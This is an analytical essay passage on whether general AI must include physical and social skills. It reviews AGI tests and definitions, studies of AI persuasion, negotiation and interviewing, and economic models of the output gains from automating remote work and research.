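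Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made the test harder. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI could do five things by 2029, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The other four were to follow a film, follow a novel, write a long program without bugs and translate mathematical proofs into formal code. But Marcus did not treat physical skill as indispensable. Musk would win if AI managed three of the five, so he could win even if no AI could cook. Marcus later drew up a list of ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and cooking is not on it.

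The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about general AI that includes a physical task. Among other requirements, the system must be able to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions when equipped with suitable robotic parts. This requires fine finger control, but the work takes place at a table with parts that are known in advance, so it is much more predictable than cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

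A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with decades of proposed tests for AGI, including the coffee and employment tests. It states that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang named one when they said AGI had arrived. The Astra results it cites cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work. For example, the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists much the same strengths, all of them things a model does through a computer.

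Having no result on a physical test is different from failing one, because a language model can be connected to a robot. But AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what another has done. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then helped to check the solution. Similarly, a company with an excellent language model and a separate program for controlling robots does not yet have one system with both abilities.

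### The argument from breadth

Researchers who want the definition to include physical ability make three arguments. The simplest is about the word "general". If remote work accounts for about 46% of American wages, a system that can do only remote work can't do more than half of paid work, measured by wages, and "general" seems an odd name for it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is not general, partly because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion.

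They conclude, however, that researchers should stop using the word "general", not that AI needs a body. Their reason is that people aren't general either. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered to their survival and left them poor at most others. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program, and no person can match a bat at navigating by echo.

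This makes it hard to use their complaint as an argument for including physical work. If a definition is "not general" because it leaves out walking, then it is also "not general" if it leaves out echolocation, so even a list of everything people can do would fail. Anyone who wants the scope to be human work, including manual work, needs a reason for choosing that scope. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, concedes that generality is always relative to a stated scope, performance standard and budget.

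In reply to an earlier version of the critique, Hassabis and Musk said that brains are general in another sense, since they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but few people who talk about AGI mean a system that can handle all possible problems. Their appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem, has the same problem. The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. It doesn't prevent one system from being good at law, chemistry and programming, as Astra is.

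They would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to outperform people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Read literally, this definition requires more physical ability than any of the cognitive definitions, because people can lay bricks. But they expect specialised systems to do the work, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry.

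### The argument from understanding

Another argument is that a system cannot understand the world without acting in it. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes intelligence as the product of a closed loop in which an agent perceives, decides, acts, and perceives what has changed. *Physical AI* gives the example of a drawer that won't open because it is latched, jammed or badly gripped. The drawer fails to move in all three cases, and a careful tug may reveal more about the cause than any amount of looking.

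*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) goes further and hypothesises that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It suggests that language models may have only "simulated" general intelligence. It argues that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of people is evolutionarily continuous with that of animals such as chimpanzees. But all of those agents also eat, sleep and grow from a single cell, so these examples alone cannot show which of their shared features intelligence requires.

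*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defends the moderate claim that a body provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. It draws on several kinds of evidence indicating that people's concepts are grounded in sensing and moving. This evidence is not enough to support the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence against the strong claim. The benchmark's games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the goal and work out how the game responds. According to AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It acted and learned from the consequences, as the embodied view requires, but without a body. But the games have exact rules and no friction, so Astra might still be poor at working out what is wrong with the drawer.

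If understanding did turn out to require a body, developers would have to include robots in the training, as Morris and colleagues already allow. But the finished system would not necessarily need a body, and a test would not necessarily need to include physical work. A written test with enough questions about drawers, knots and ladders should reveal whether a system understands them.

### The argument from forecasting

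The remaining argument is based on how people use the definition. Suppose a finance ministry treats the arrival of general AI as the signal that growth will jump and demand for labour will collapse. If its definition covers only cognitive tasks, the signal may come while builders, farmers and care homes are still short of workers. Foresight Institute's *AI* points out that defining AI by the ability to do human jobs has the advantage of also settling when AI will have a major economic impact.

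One reason to define general AI by human work is that the economy pays for that work. The argument is sound for anyone who wants a single threshold to predict economic change, but AI may transform the economy before it reaches that threshold. AI could qualify as transformative in Karnofsky's sense by doing science, or by doing the tasks that earn half the world's wages, long before machines could do every job. Nilsson's test is less prone to this problem because it gives a percentage instead of a pass or fail.

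The physical tests also leave out cost. A robot that made coffee in any kitchen for £400 a cup would pass Wozniak's coffee test but wouldn't change the catering trade. The coffee test also requires hardly any social skill, so a robot could pass it and still be useless on a hospital ward. Nilsson's test does include jobs that depend on dealing with people.

The evidence needed to assess this argument is incomplete even for office work. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, which leaves open whether the model meets the economic standard in OpenAI's charter. A high score would have settled only part of the question, since GDPval covers work that people do on computers.

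### What the paralysed physicist can answer

Defenders of the cognitive view reply that a physicist who loses the use of her limbs is still generally intelligent. This answers the argument from breadth, because if being unable to lay bricks doesn't make her intelligence narrow, it doesn't by itself make a machine's narrow either.

She is weaker evidence against the argument from understanding, because she learned about weight, balance and friction while she could still move. People who have had severe movement disorders since birth and reason normally are better evidence. But they too can see, hear and feel, so they show only that a person can reason normally with much less movement than usual.

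The reply does not weaken the argument from forecasting. A workforce of people as clever as the physicist and as unable to move could not bring in a harvest. She can run her household because other people carry out her instructions. Whether people could do the same for AI across a whole economy depends on their numbers, training and pay, not on how intelligence is defined.

### Physical AGI

*Physical AI* gives the more demanding goal its own name. It defines *physical AGI* as a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and solves unfamiliar problems in many domains about as well as capable people do. The definition has four dimensions:

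- **Breadth** is the range of tasks, objects, tools, places and robot bodies with which the system can act effectively. The number of named tasks is a poor guide to it, since many tasks use the same grasp, while a small change in friction can require quite different control.
- **Depth** is how well the system performs within that range, including whether it can keep a long sequence of actions on track after a slip.
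- **Plasticity** is how cheaply it can learn something new when its existing skills fail. The cost includes trials, time, computing, supervision and risk.
- **Continuity** is how far the benefit of what it learns lasts and helps it later.

Breadth and depth correspond to the two scales that Morris and colleagues use. Plasticity and continuity concern learning, which is also where Astra falls short under the cognitive definitions. So both camps largely agree that a general system has to keep learning, even though they differ on whether it must act in the physical world.

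To test for progress, an evaluator would fix the computing power, human help and safety limits, then find the conditions under which a robot still meets a given standard. A robot that has learned to put jars into wide boxes shows *direct transfer* if it can pick up a jar with an unfamiliar surface using its existing skills. It shows *episodic adaptation* if it works out how to fit the jar into a narrow box but has to start again the next day. It achieves *persistent capability expansion* only if it retains the new skill without losing old skills or the ability to learn more.

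This definition helps guard against reading too much into impressive videos. *Physical AI* notes that Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 did household tasks in homes that were not in its training data. This shows breadth, but not that the model could cope with any change in friction or in the robot's body. Having a body doesn't make a system general either, since a humanoid robot with a fixed set of skills is still narrow. The definition's main weakness is that physical AGI has no agreed tests or numerical threshold, so "comparable to capable humans" is as open to dispute as "most cognitive tasks".

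### Separate scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates physical skills separately from other abilities, so it doesn't have to decide whether general AI needs them. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales of five levels, with the fifth level meaning that AI matches people across the whole ability. Seven of the scales cover language; problem solving; creativity; vision; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other two are manipulation, which is about handling objects, and robotic intelligence, which is about a whole robot acting by itself in changing surroundings.

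The ratings describe AI in late 2024, when language, creativity, vision and knowledge were at level 3 and everything else was at level 2. Manipulation and problem solving were therefore both at level 2, although levels on different scales aren't strictly comparable. The ratings are now out of date because problem solving has improved enormously since then.

The separate scales are still useful because someone planning for care homes can look up social interaction and manipulation and ignore creativity, while a software firm can look up creativity and ignore the other two. For forecasting, they are better than defining "general" to include every ability, because a single grade hides which ability is missing. But they don't show how much output would rise if only some of the scales reached level 5.

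### What the choice does to forecast dates

Metaculus has a second question, about a "weakly general" AI that needs no robot. The system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of common-sense reading, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. In early 2025 the median forecast was around 2027 for this system and around 2030 or 2031 for the one that builds the model car. These forecasts were made before Astra and are out of date, but they suggest a gap of three or four years between the two systems.

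The robot accounts for only part of that gap. The harder question also includes a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, exam questions in dozens of subjects and a set of programming problems. Still, forecasters in 2025 evidently did not think adding a physical task would delay general AI by decades.

Surveys of AI researchers have found much larger gaps. Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could be built to do the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

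| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

All three surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Both questions include physical work, so the time robots need to catch up doesn't explain the later dates for occupations. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. One possible explanation for the difference is that the occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine. The change of wording moved the answers by about 70 years or more, far more than the gap between Metaculus's two questions.

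## Social skills, and which of them need a person present

Minsky predicted that machines would grease cars and play office politics. These tasks take physical and social skills, which paid work demands and chess doesn't. Many jobs, including an electrician's, require both, so a machine that could do the usual range of human jobs would need both too. Economists have treated physical and social skills as separate obstacles to automation.

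### The barriers of 2013

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that computers could already take over almost any task for which someone could gather enough data. They made three exceptions:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled to identify objects in a cluttered home, grip irregular ones and recover after dropping something.
- **Creative intelligence.** Nobody could say what makes a joke or a painting good clearly enough to put it into a program.
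- **Social intelligence.** Computers were poor at recognising emotions in real time and worse at responding to them. Even in typed conversation, the entrants for an annual Turing test competition had failed to pass for people.

Frey and Osborne rated occupations on nine measures from O\*NET, a US government database that describes jobs. Four of these cover social intelligence: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Frey and Osborne expected jobs that depend on any of the skills measured to stay with people for another decade or two. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical classifier on the labels and applied it to 702 occupations. From the results, they estimated that 47% of jobs were exposed to automation. Their method ranked public relations specialists as safer than dishwashers, which now looks doubtful because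 chatbots can draft press releases but can't wash dishes.

Creative intelligence is the barrier to automation that has weakened most. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne still thought, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, that AI recombined existing ideas and that language models competed with average talent, not superstars. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

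Perception and manipulation have been harder to automate. Frey and Osborne point out that engineers have mostly automated manual work by rearranging it to suit the machine. For example, electric lights controlled from a substation made lamplighters unnecessary, so nobody had to build a robot to climb lampposts.

By 2023, some researchers thought that AI could potentially take over any social task that people can do remotely. They still expected in-person work to stay with people because "LLMs don't have bodies", which is a physical limitation rather than a lack of social intelligence.

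### Why employers pay for social skill

Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that jobs requiring a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all American jobs between 1980 and 2012. The share of jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Wages rose by about 26% in jobs requiring a lot of both, compared with 5.9% in jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little social skill.

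Deming also compared two groups of workers aged 25 to 33, one that started work around the mid-1980s and one that started in the mid-2000s. A person one standard deviation above average in social skill was 0.7 percentage points more likely to work full time in the earlier group and 3 points more likely in the later group. The associated wage gain rose from about 2% to 3.7%. The wage return to cognitive skill fell by about a quarter over the same period but was still roughly four times the return to social skill.

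Deming explains the value of social skill with a model in which workers "trade tasks". Suppose two colleagues both have to analyse data and write reports. One is relatively better at analysis and the other at writing, so they gain by swapping. But every swap loses something to misunderstanding, delay and friction. Let S be the fraction of a task's value that survives the swap, which is higher when both people have good social skills, and let θ measure how much their relative strengths differ from task to task. The share of tasks that each keeps doing for themselves, instead of specialising, is then

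−ln S / θ.

If colleagues lose a third of the value in each swap (S = 2/3) and θ is 1, each keeps about 41% of the tasks instead of swapping them. If they get on better and lose only a tenth, the share falls to about 11%. Social skill is worth more when colleagues' strengths are more uneven, because they gain more from swapping, and it is worth more to able people because they have more to offer.

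In Deming's model, social skill produces nothing by itself and only makes it easier to divide work among people with different strengths. This has an implication for AI that Deming doesn't draw. A single system that was equally good at analysis and writing would not need to trade those tasks with anyone, so AI could reduce the need for social skill inside an office even without having much of it. It would still have to coordinate with whoever did the physical work, including any human staff it managed.

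The employment figures are also weaker evidence of a lasting barrier than they may seem. They end in 2012, and Deming suggests that the trend arose because computers were still very poor at reading people. The figures show that social skill was scarce while computers had that limitation.

### Persuading, negotiating and interviewing by text or voice

The best evidence that this has changed concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political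 chat.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still finished about four points behind it. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

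The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Even so, tying with some of the world's best debaters at their own pace shows that the AI has considerable persuasive skill.

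In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic. That rating measures only how the conversation felt to them, but sales and advice depend on the customer's impression.

Earlier studies were less favourable to AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the existing comparisons and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The results varied greatly with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. This is compatible with the result from Hackenburg and colleagues, who used newer models and long exchanges, which favour AI.

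Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour. Supplying information about an issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to take actions such as signing a petition. In the charity experiment, the AI instead described what a donation would achieve.

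A persuader also has to get people's attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. With some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after one openly persuasive conversation. Even after the researchers had changed the home page to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. Getting attention is much of the job in advertising and cold calling, but it matters less for a bank's helpline or a shop's enquiry desk, where the customer starts the conversation.

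Evidence on negotiation is thinner. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes bargaining games in which groups of language models created about as much total value as groups of people. The models made cautious offers that other models usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. In simulated supply-chain deals, language models reached agreement more often than people did. According to Frey and Osborne, Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers in 2023. None of this evidence covers negotiations over a merger or a strike.

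AI's social skills have been tested in real job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. An earlier summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), adds that 18% more started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, as ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) notes, so the result may not carry over to senior posts. Recruiters still had to review the AI's interviews, which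 took them about twice as long, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of those interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

### Caring, teaching and policing in the room

Some work that needs social skills can't be done remotely because it is also manual. A nursery teacher comforts a crying child while cleaning a grazed knee, and has to catch a child who runs for the gate. A police officer tries to talk a drunk man into going home but must be able to restrain him if that fails. Frey and Osborne's measure of "assisting and caring for others" also combines social and physical work, since O\*NET's description of it includes medical attention and personal assistance as well as emotional support.

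The main obstacle to automating these jobs is the robotics. A language model could supply the conversation, but lifting a frail person safely requires a capable robot. The robot would also have to coordinate lifting with conversation, because a carer who feels a patient stiffen has to stop lifting and start reassuring them. That coordination depends on sensing and control at least as much as on social understanding.

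In other jobs, people meet in person even though the work isn't physical. Frey and Osborne give the example of venture capital. When the pandemic moved the industry online, investors missed the informal information they had picked up in meetings and relied more on their existing networks and past partners. Frey and Osborne also argue that the trust built in personal relationships probably helps some doctors persuade patients to take life-saving medicines. Putting a humanoid robot in the room wouldn't obviously replace either kind of trust, so automating this work depends less on robotics than on whether people will accept a machine.

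Presence may add less to persuasion than people assume. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But the persuaders in their own experiments were strangers who talked for 15 minutes. None of these experiments tested whether a persuader could keep a client for ten years or win back one who felt cheated, and these skills remain largely untested in AI.

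### When people want a human anyway

People sometimes treat a machine worse because it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated this effect by labelling some players as AI when all of them were human. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree a split without the third. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out more often. Telling players that the AI was acting for a human made little difference.

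An older field study suggests that the effect can be larger when the request is unwelcome. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The lender left the smallest debts to AI permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days, so the researchers could compare debts just above and below the cutoff. After a month, the AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount, and after a year the gap was still about 5 points. Borrowers promised the AI payment less often and broke more of those promises.

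The AI callers dated from around 2021 and held shorter, more uniform conversations than people did, so much of the gap may have come from weak technology that has since improved. But better speech wouldn't necessarily make people feel bound by a promise to a machine. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI callers disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI, sales fell by 80%.

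Other evidence points the opposite way. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. In the recruitment study, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, a preference eWeek links to convenience. People seem to mind a machine more when it asks them for money or competes with them for a share than when it saves them time.

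None of these studies measured how much more customers would pay to deal with a person, which a forecast of demand would need. The bargaining result suggests how firms might respond. A company might accept 18% worse terms on a small contract if the AI cost far less than a negotiator's salary, but it would be foolish to do so on a very large one. Frey and Osborne report that Amazon followed this pattern in 2023, giving leading brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and using AI for smaller contracts.

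The law can also reserve work for people, for instance by requiring a human judge to pass sentence. Such a rule limits how much a country uses AI, however capable the AI is, until legislators change it.

### Is social skill a separate barrier?

In people, social skill is partly separate from intelligence. Deming cites an experiment in which scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes predicted how well groups worked together, even after controlling for their members' average intelligence. If machines were like people in this respect, a machine could excel at mathematics but still deal badly with customers.

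Language models haven't developed that way. Of Frey and Osborne's four social measures, people can exercise persuasion, negotiation and much of perceptiveness by telephone or text. AI now does well at persuasion and at least passably at negotiation. The fourth measure, caring for others, largely requires a body. The OECD's low rating for social interaction predates most of these experiments. Social skill now adds little to the limits that robotics already places on what AI can do, though it may matter more in long relationships, where evidence is lacking. The preference for humans limits demand for AI rather than what AI can do.

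Forecasters of AI's economic effects should therefore group most remote social work with cognitive work, and hands-on social work with manual work. The table does this for a heat pump and for services in which dealing with people is much of what the customer buys.

| Kind of social work | Making and installing a heat pump | Care, schooling and policing | What limits AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By text or voice | Ordering parts, recruiting, selling, booking visits, handling complaints | Advice lines, appointments, tutoring older pupils | Mostly access to people and their attention |
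| Hands-on | Showing an apprentice how to bend a pipe, working around an anxious owner | Bathing, comforting small children, restraining someone | Robots |
| Reserved for people by preference or law | The largest supply contracts, talks with a trade union | A trusted family doctor, a judge's sentence | Trust, custom and legislation |

Supplying a heat pump requires social skills mostly when firms deal with each other or with customers, and much of this already happens by telephone and email. AI could do a large part of it without a body, which would leave manufacturing and installation as the bottlenecks. A care home would gain much less, because its residents still need someone to get them out of bed.

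## The view that automating cognitive work is enough to transform the economy

Some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy even without a body, though they accept that it would leave bricklaying and bathing patients to people. They note that people already do a large amount of work at a computer. They also think AI could do most of the work of research without hands, and that research makes manual work more productive too.

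In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett calculated how much American output would rise if AI could do all remote work but nothing else. The answer depends on how much work is remote and on how easily remote work can replace other work.

### How much work is remote

Barnett had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, read the task descriptions in the O\*NET database and label each task as remote or not. It labelled 34% of them remote. He checked a small random sample by hand, and the labels seemed accurate.

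In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified whole jobs, excluding any that met even one of 15 conditions from O\*NET's surveys, such as working outdoors every day or having to handle and move objects. The remaining jobs made up 37% of American employment and, because they pay better than average, 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound, since their conditions exclude only jobs that clearly can't be done at home. The 37% includes 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers, and would fall by about six percentage points without them.

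The 34% and the 37% count different work, so neither confirms the other. Barnett's figure includes an electrician's load calculations, which Dingel and Neiman's leaves out. Theirs includes a primary school teacher's entire job, even the parts that need her in the classroom. When Barnett looked for occupations that could go remote as a whole, he found that only 13% had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, or 18% if he looked at just the top three. He says Dingel and Neiman's figure is higher because they were asking what people could manage from home in a pandemic, when everyone accepted lower standards.

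If remote tasks were scattered at random, fewer than 1% of occupations would have all five of their tasks be remote. So remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but many also belong to jobs that require physical work. This matters for forecasts because an electrician whose paperwork is automated can spend the freed hours pulling cable without retraining or finding a new employer.

American figures are too high for the world as a whole. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do more than 40% of jobs from home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but fewer than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries where income per head is less than a third of the American level, the share may be only half as high as in the United States.

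### Barnett's calculation

Barnett put the 34% into the constant-elasticity formula for total output. Suppose AI multiplies remote labour by 1,000 and the amount of other work stays the same. Output then rises as follows:

- **Elasticity 0.5:** 1 / (0.34/1,000 + 0.66) = 1.51 times
- **Elasticity 1:** 1,000^0.34 = 10.5 times
- **Elasticity 10:** (0.34 × 1,000^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9) = 303 times

Barnett also assumes that about half of the displaced workers take up in-person work. Of every 100 workers, 34 start in remote work and 17 of those move, which raises the number in other work from 66 to 83. At an elasticity of 0.5, the shift raises the gain from 1.51 times to 1.90 times. At an elasticity of 10, it makes almost no difference because output depends little on in-person work.

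The table repeats the calculation with two other weights for remote work: the 13% of occupations that look entirely remote, and the 46% of wages. The wage figure is arguably the best choice, since the weight in the formula corresponds to remote work's initial share of income.

| Weight of remote work | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.5, half of displaced workers move | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 10 |
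|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 2.5 | 105 |
| 34% (Barnett) | 1.51 | 1.90 | 10.5 | 303 |
| 46% | 1.85 | 2.39 | 24 | 423 |

(For the 46% row, the movers are half of the 37% of workers who hold those jobs.)

The result depends far more on the elasticity than on the weight. Using the largest weight instead of the smallest raises it by about 60% at an elasticity of 0.5 and fourfold at an elasticity of 10. With Barnett's weight, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 10 multiplies the result by 200. Better surveys of remote work would therefore settle very little.

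The number of machines also matters more when the elasticity is high. A thousandfold increase in remote labour would mean tens of billions of digital workers. Barnett estimates that running ten billion of them continuously would need computing power equal to about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, which he thinks the world could have in the early 2030s. At an elasticity of 0.5, far fewer workers would produce most of the gain, because a tenfold increase in remote labour already multiplies output by 1.44. At an elasticity of 10, a tenfold increase multiplies output by 3.8, but most of the gain comes from the machines added after that.

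Barnett treats an elasticity of 0.5, which economists use for substitution between food and other goods, as a pessimistic floor. He thinks the true value is well above 1, citing evidence from the pandemic and from studies of skilled and unskilled workers. He thinks it highly likely that American output would more than double and probable that it would rise tenfold, and he doesn't rule out a hundredfold rise. His central forecast is more cautious than his optimistic elasticity of 10 would imply, since that value would give a 31-fold rise with only 100 times as much remote labour. An elasticity of about 1 is enough for a tenfold rise.

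Dingel and Neiman were more cautious about inferring a share of output from a share of jobs. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they wrote that "there are likely important complementarities" between jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't. Such complementarities would put the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of job below 1.

### A large gain or a transformation?

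Even the low results are large by historical standards. In the talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones said that American income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870. At that rate, a 1.5-fold rise takes 21 years and a 1.9-fold rise about 32. If AI brought the 1.9-fold rise in ten years, that alone would mean growth of more than 6% a year.

But this growth ends once remote work is so plentiful that more of it adds nothing, and the economy then returns to its previous growth rate. A single 1.5-fold increase is too small to count as an industrial revolution, given that American income per person has risen 18- to 20-fold since 1870. Work could still change greatly, since machines would take over a third of all tasks. But growth would change on the scale of the industrial revolution only if the elasticity were around 1 or higher, or if something kept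 raising output after the 1.5-fold increase.

### Research in place of hands

AI that only does cognitive work could make up for a shortage of manual labor through scientific research, by inventing better tools for existing workers or products that need less assembly. Barnett's formula includes a multiplier for the general level of technology, which he held fixed. Better technology raises the output of manual workers along with everyone else's. For example, a carpenter with a nail gun can put up more roof in a day than one with a hammer, even if the gun's designer has never done carpentry.

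Much historical evidence supports this argument. Jones points out that people have become richer mainly by finding better ways to do things, rather than by doing more of what they knew how to do in 1870. A journey from Illinois to California once took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes less than five hours by jet. Barnett gives research as one reason his own figures may be too low. His formula assumes that doubling every input doubles output, but in the past a larger population has also produced more ideas, which made all the inputs more productive.

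However, more researchers do not automatically bring faster growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, notes that the world has already added a great many researchers, while income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year.

### The need for experiments

Much research also requires physical work, such as growing cells, running centrifuges and giving drugs to patients. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, worked out how far this limits what AI can do for research. In his model, the speed of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the research as a whole.

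For that last quantity he relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, the elasticity between research tasks was about 0.5, the value Barnett regards as a pessimistic floor for the economy. The study compared teams of people, though, not people with machines.

Suppose that machines and materials take up a third of a laboratory's budget, roughly the American average, and that they become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Progress speeds up 1.5 times because those tasks no longer slow it down. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it saves to the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5 and makes progress 2.25 times as fast overall. If AI does only half of the non-human tasks, and microscopes, buildings and chemicals do the rest, infinitely good AI speeds progress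 up only 1.44 times.

Taking over tasks from human researchers has much more effect. If people keep a share ρ of the research tasks they do now and machines become infinitely good at everything else, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (2ρ/3)².

Automating a quarter of the human tasks speeds up progress by a factor of 4, automating half by 9, and automating nine-tenths by 225. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. To do that, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, however intelligent it is.

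Dingel and Neiman's tables give a rough idea of whether AI without a body could reach this threshold. Using surveys, they estimated that people could do 54% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences from home, and 61% of those in architecture and engineering. When they used their own judgement instead, the science figure fell to 36%. With these shares, Jones's formula allows progress to become between 5 and 15 times as fast. That range is generous, because it counts jobs instead of tasks and assumes that centrifuges and particle accelerators also become infinitely good. Still, the threshold falls within the range, so AI confined to a computer could plausibly come close to transforming research as a whole, or miss by a wide margin.

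The average hides large differences between fields. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, which consist almost entirely of thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. Events since then have fit this pattern. The AI company Anthropic, in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked quickly. Its example is the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, several of which AI was solving each month.

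### What AI has done in laboratory science

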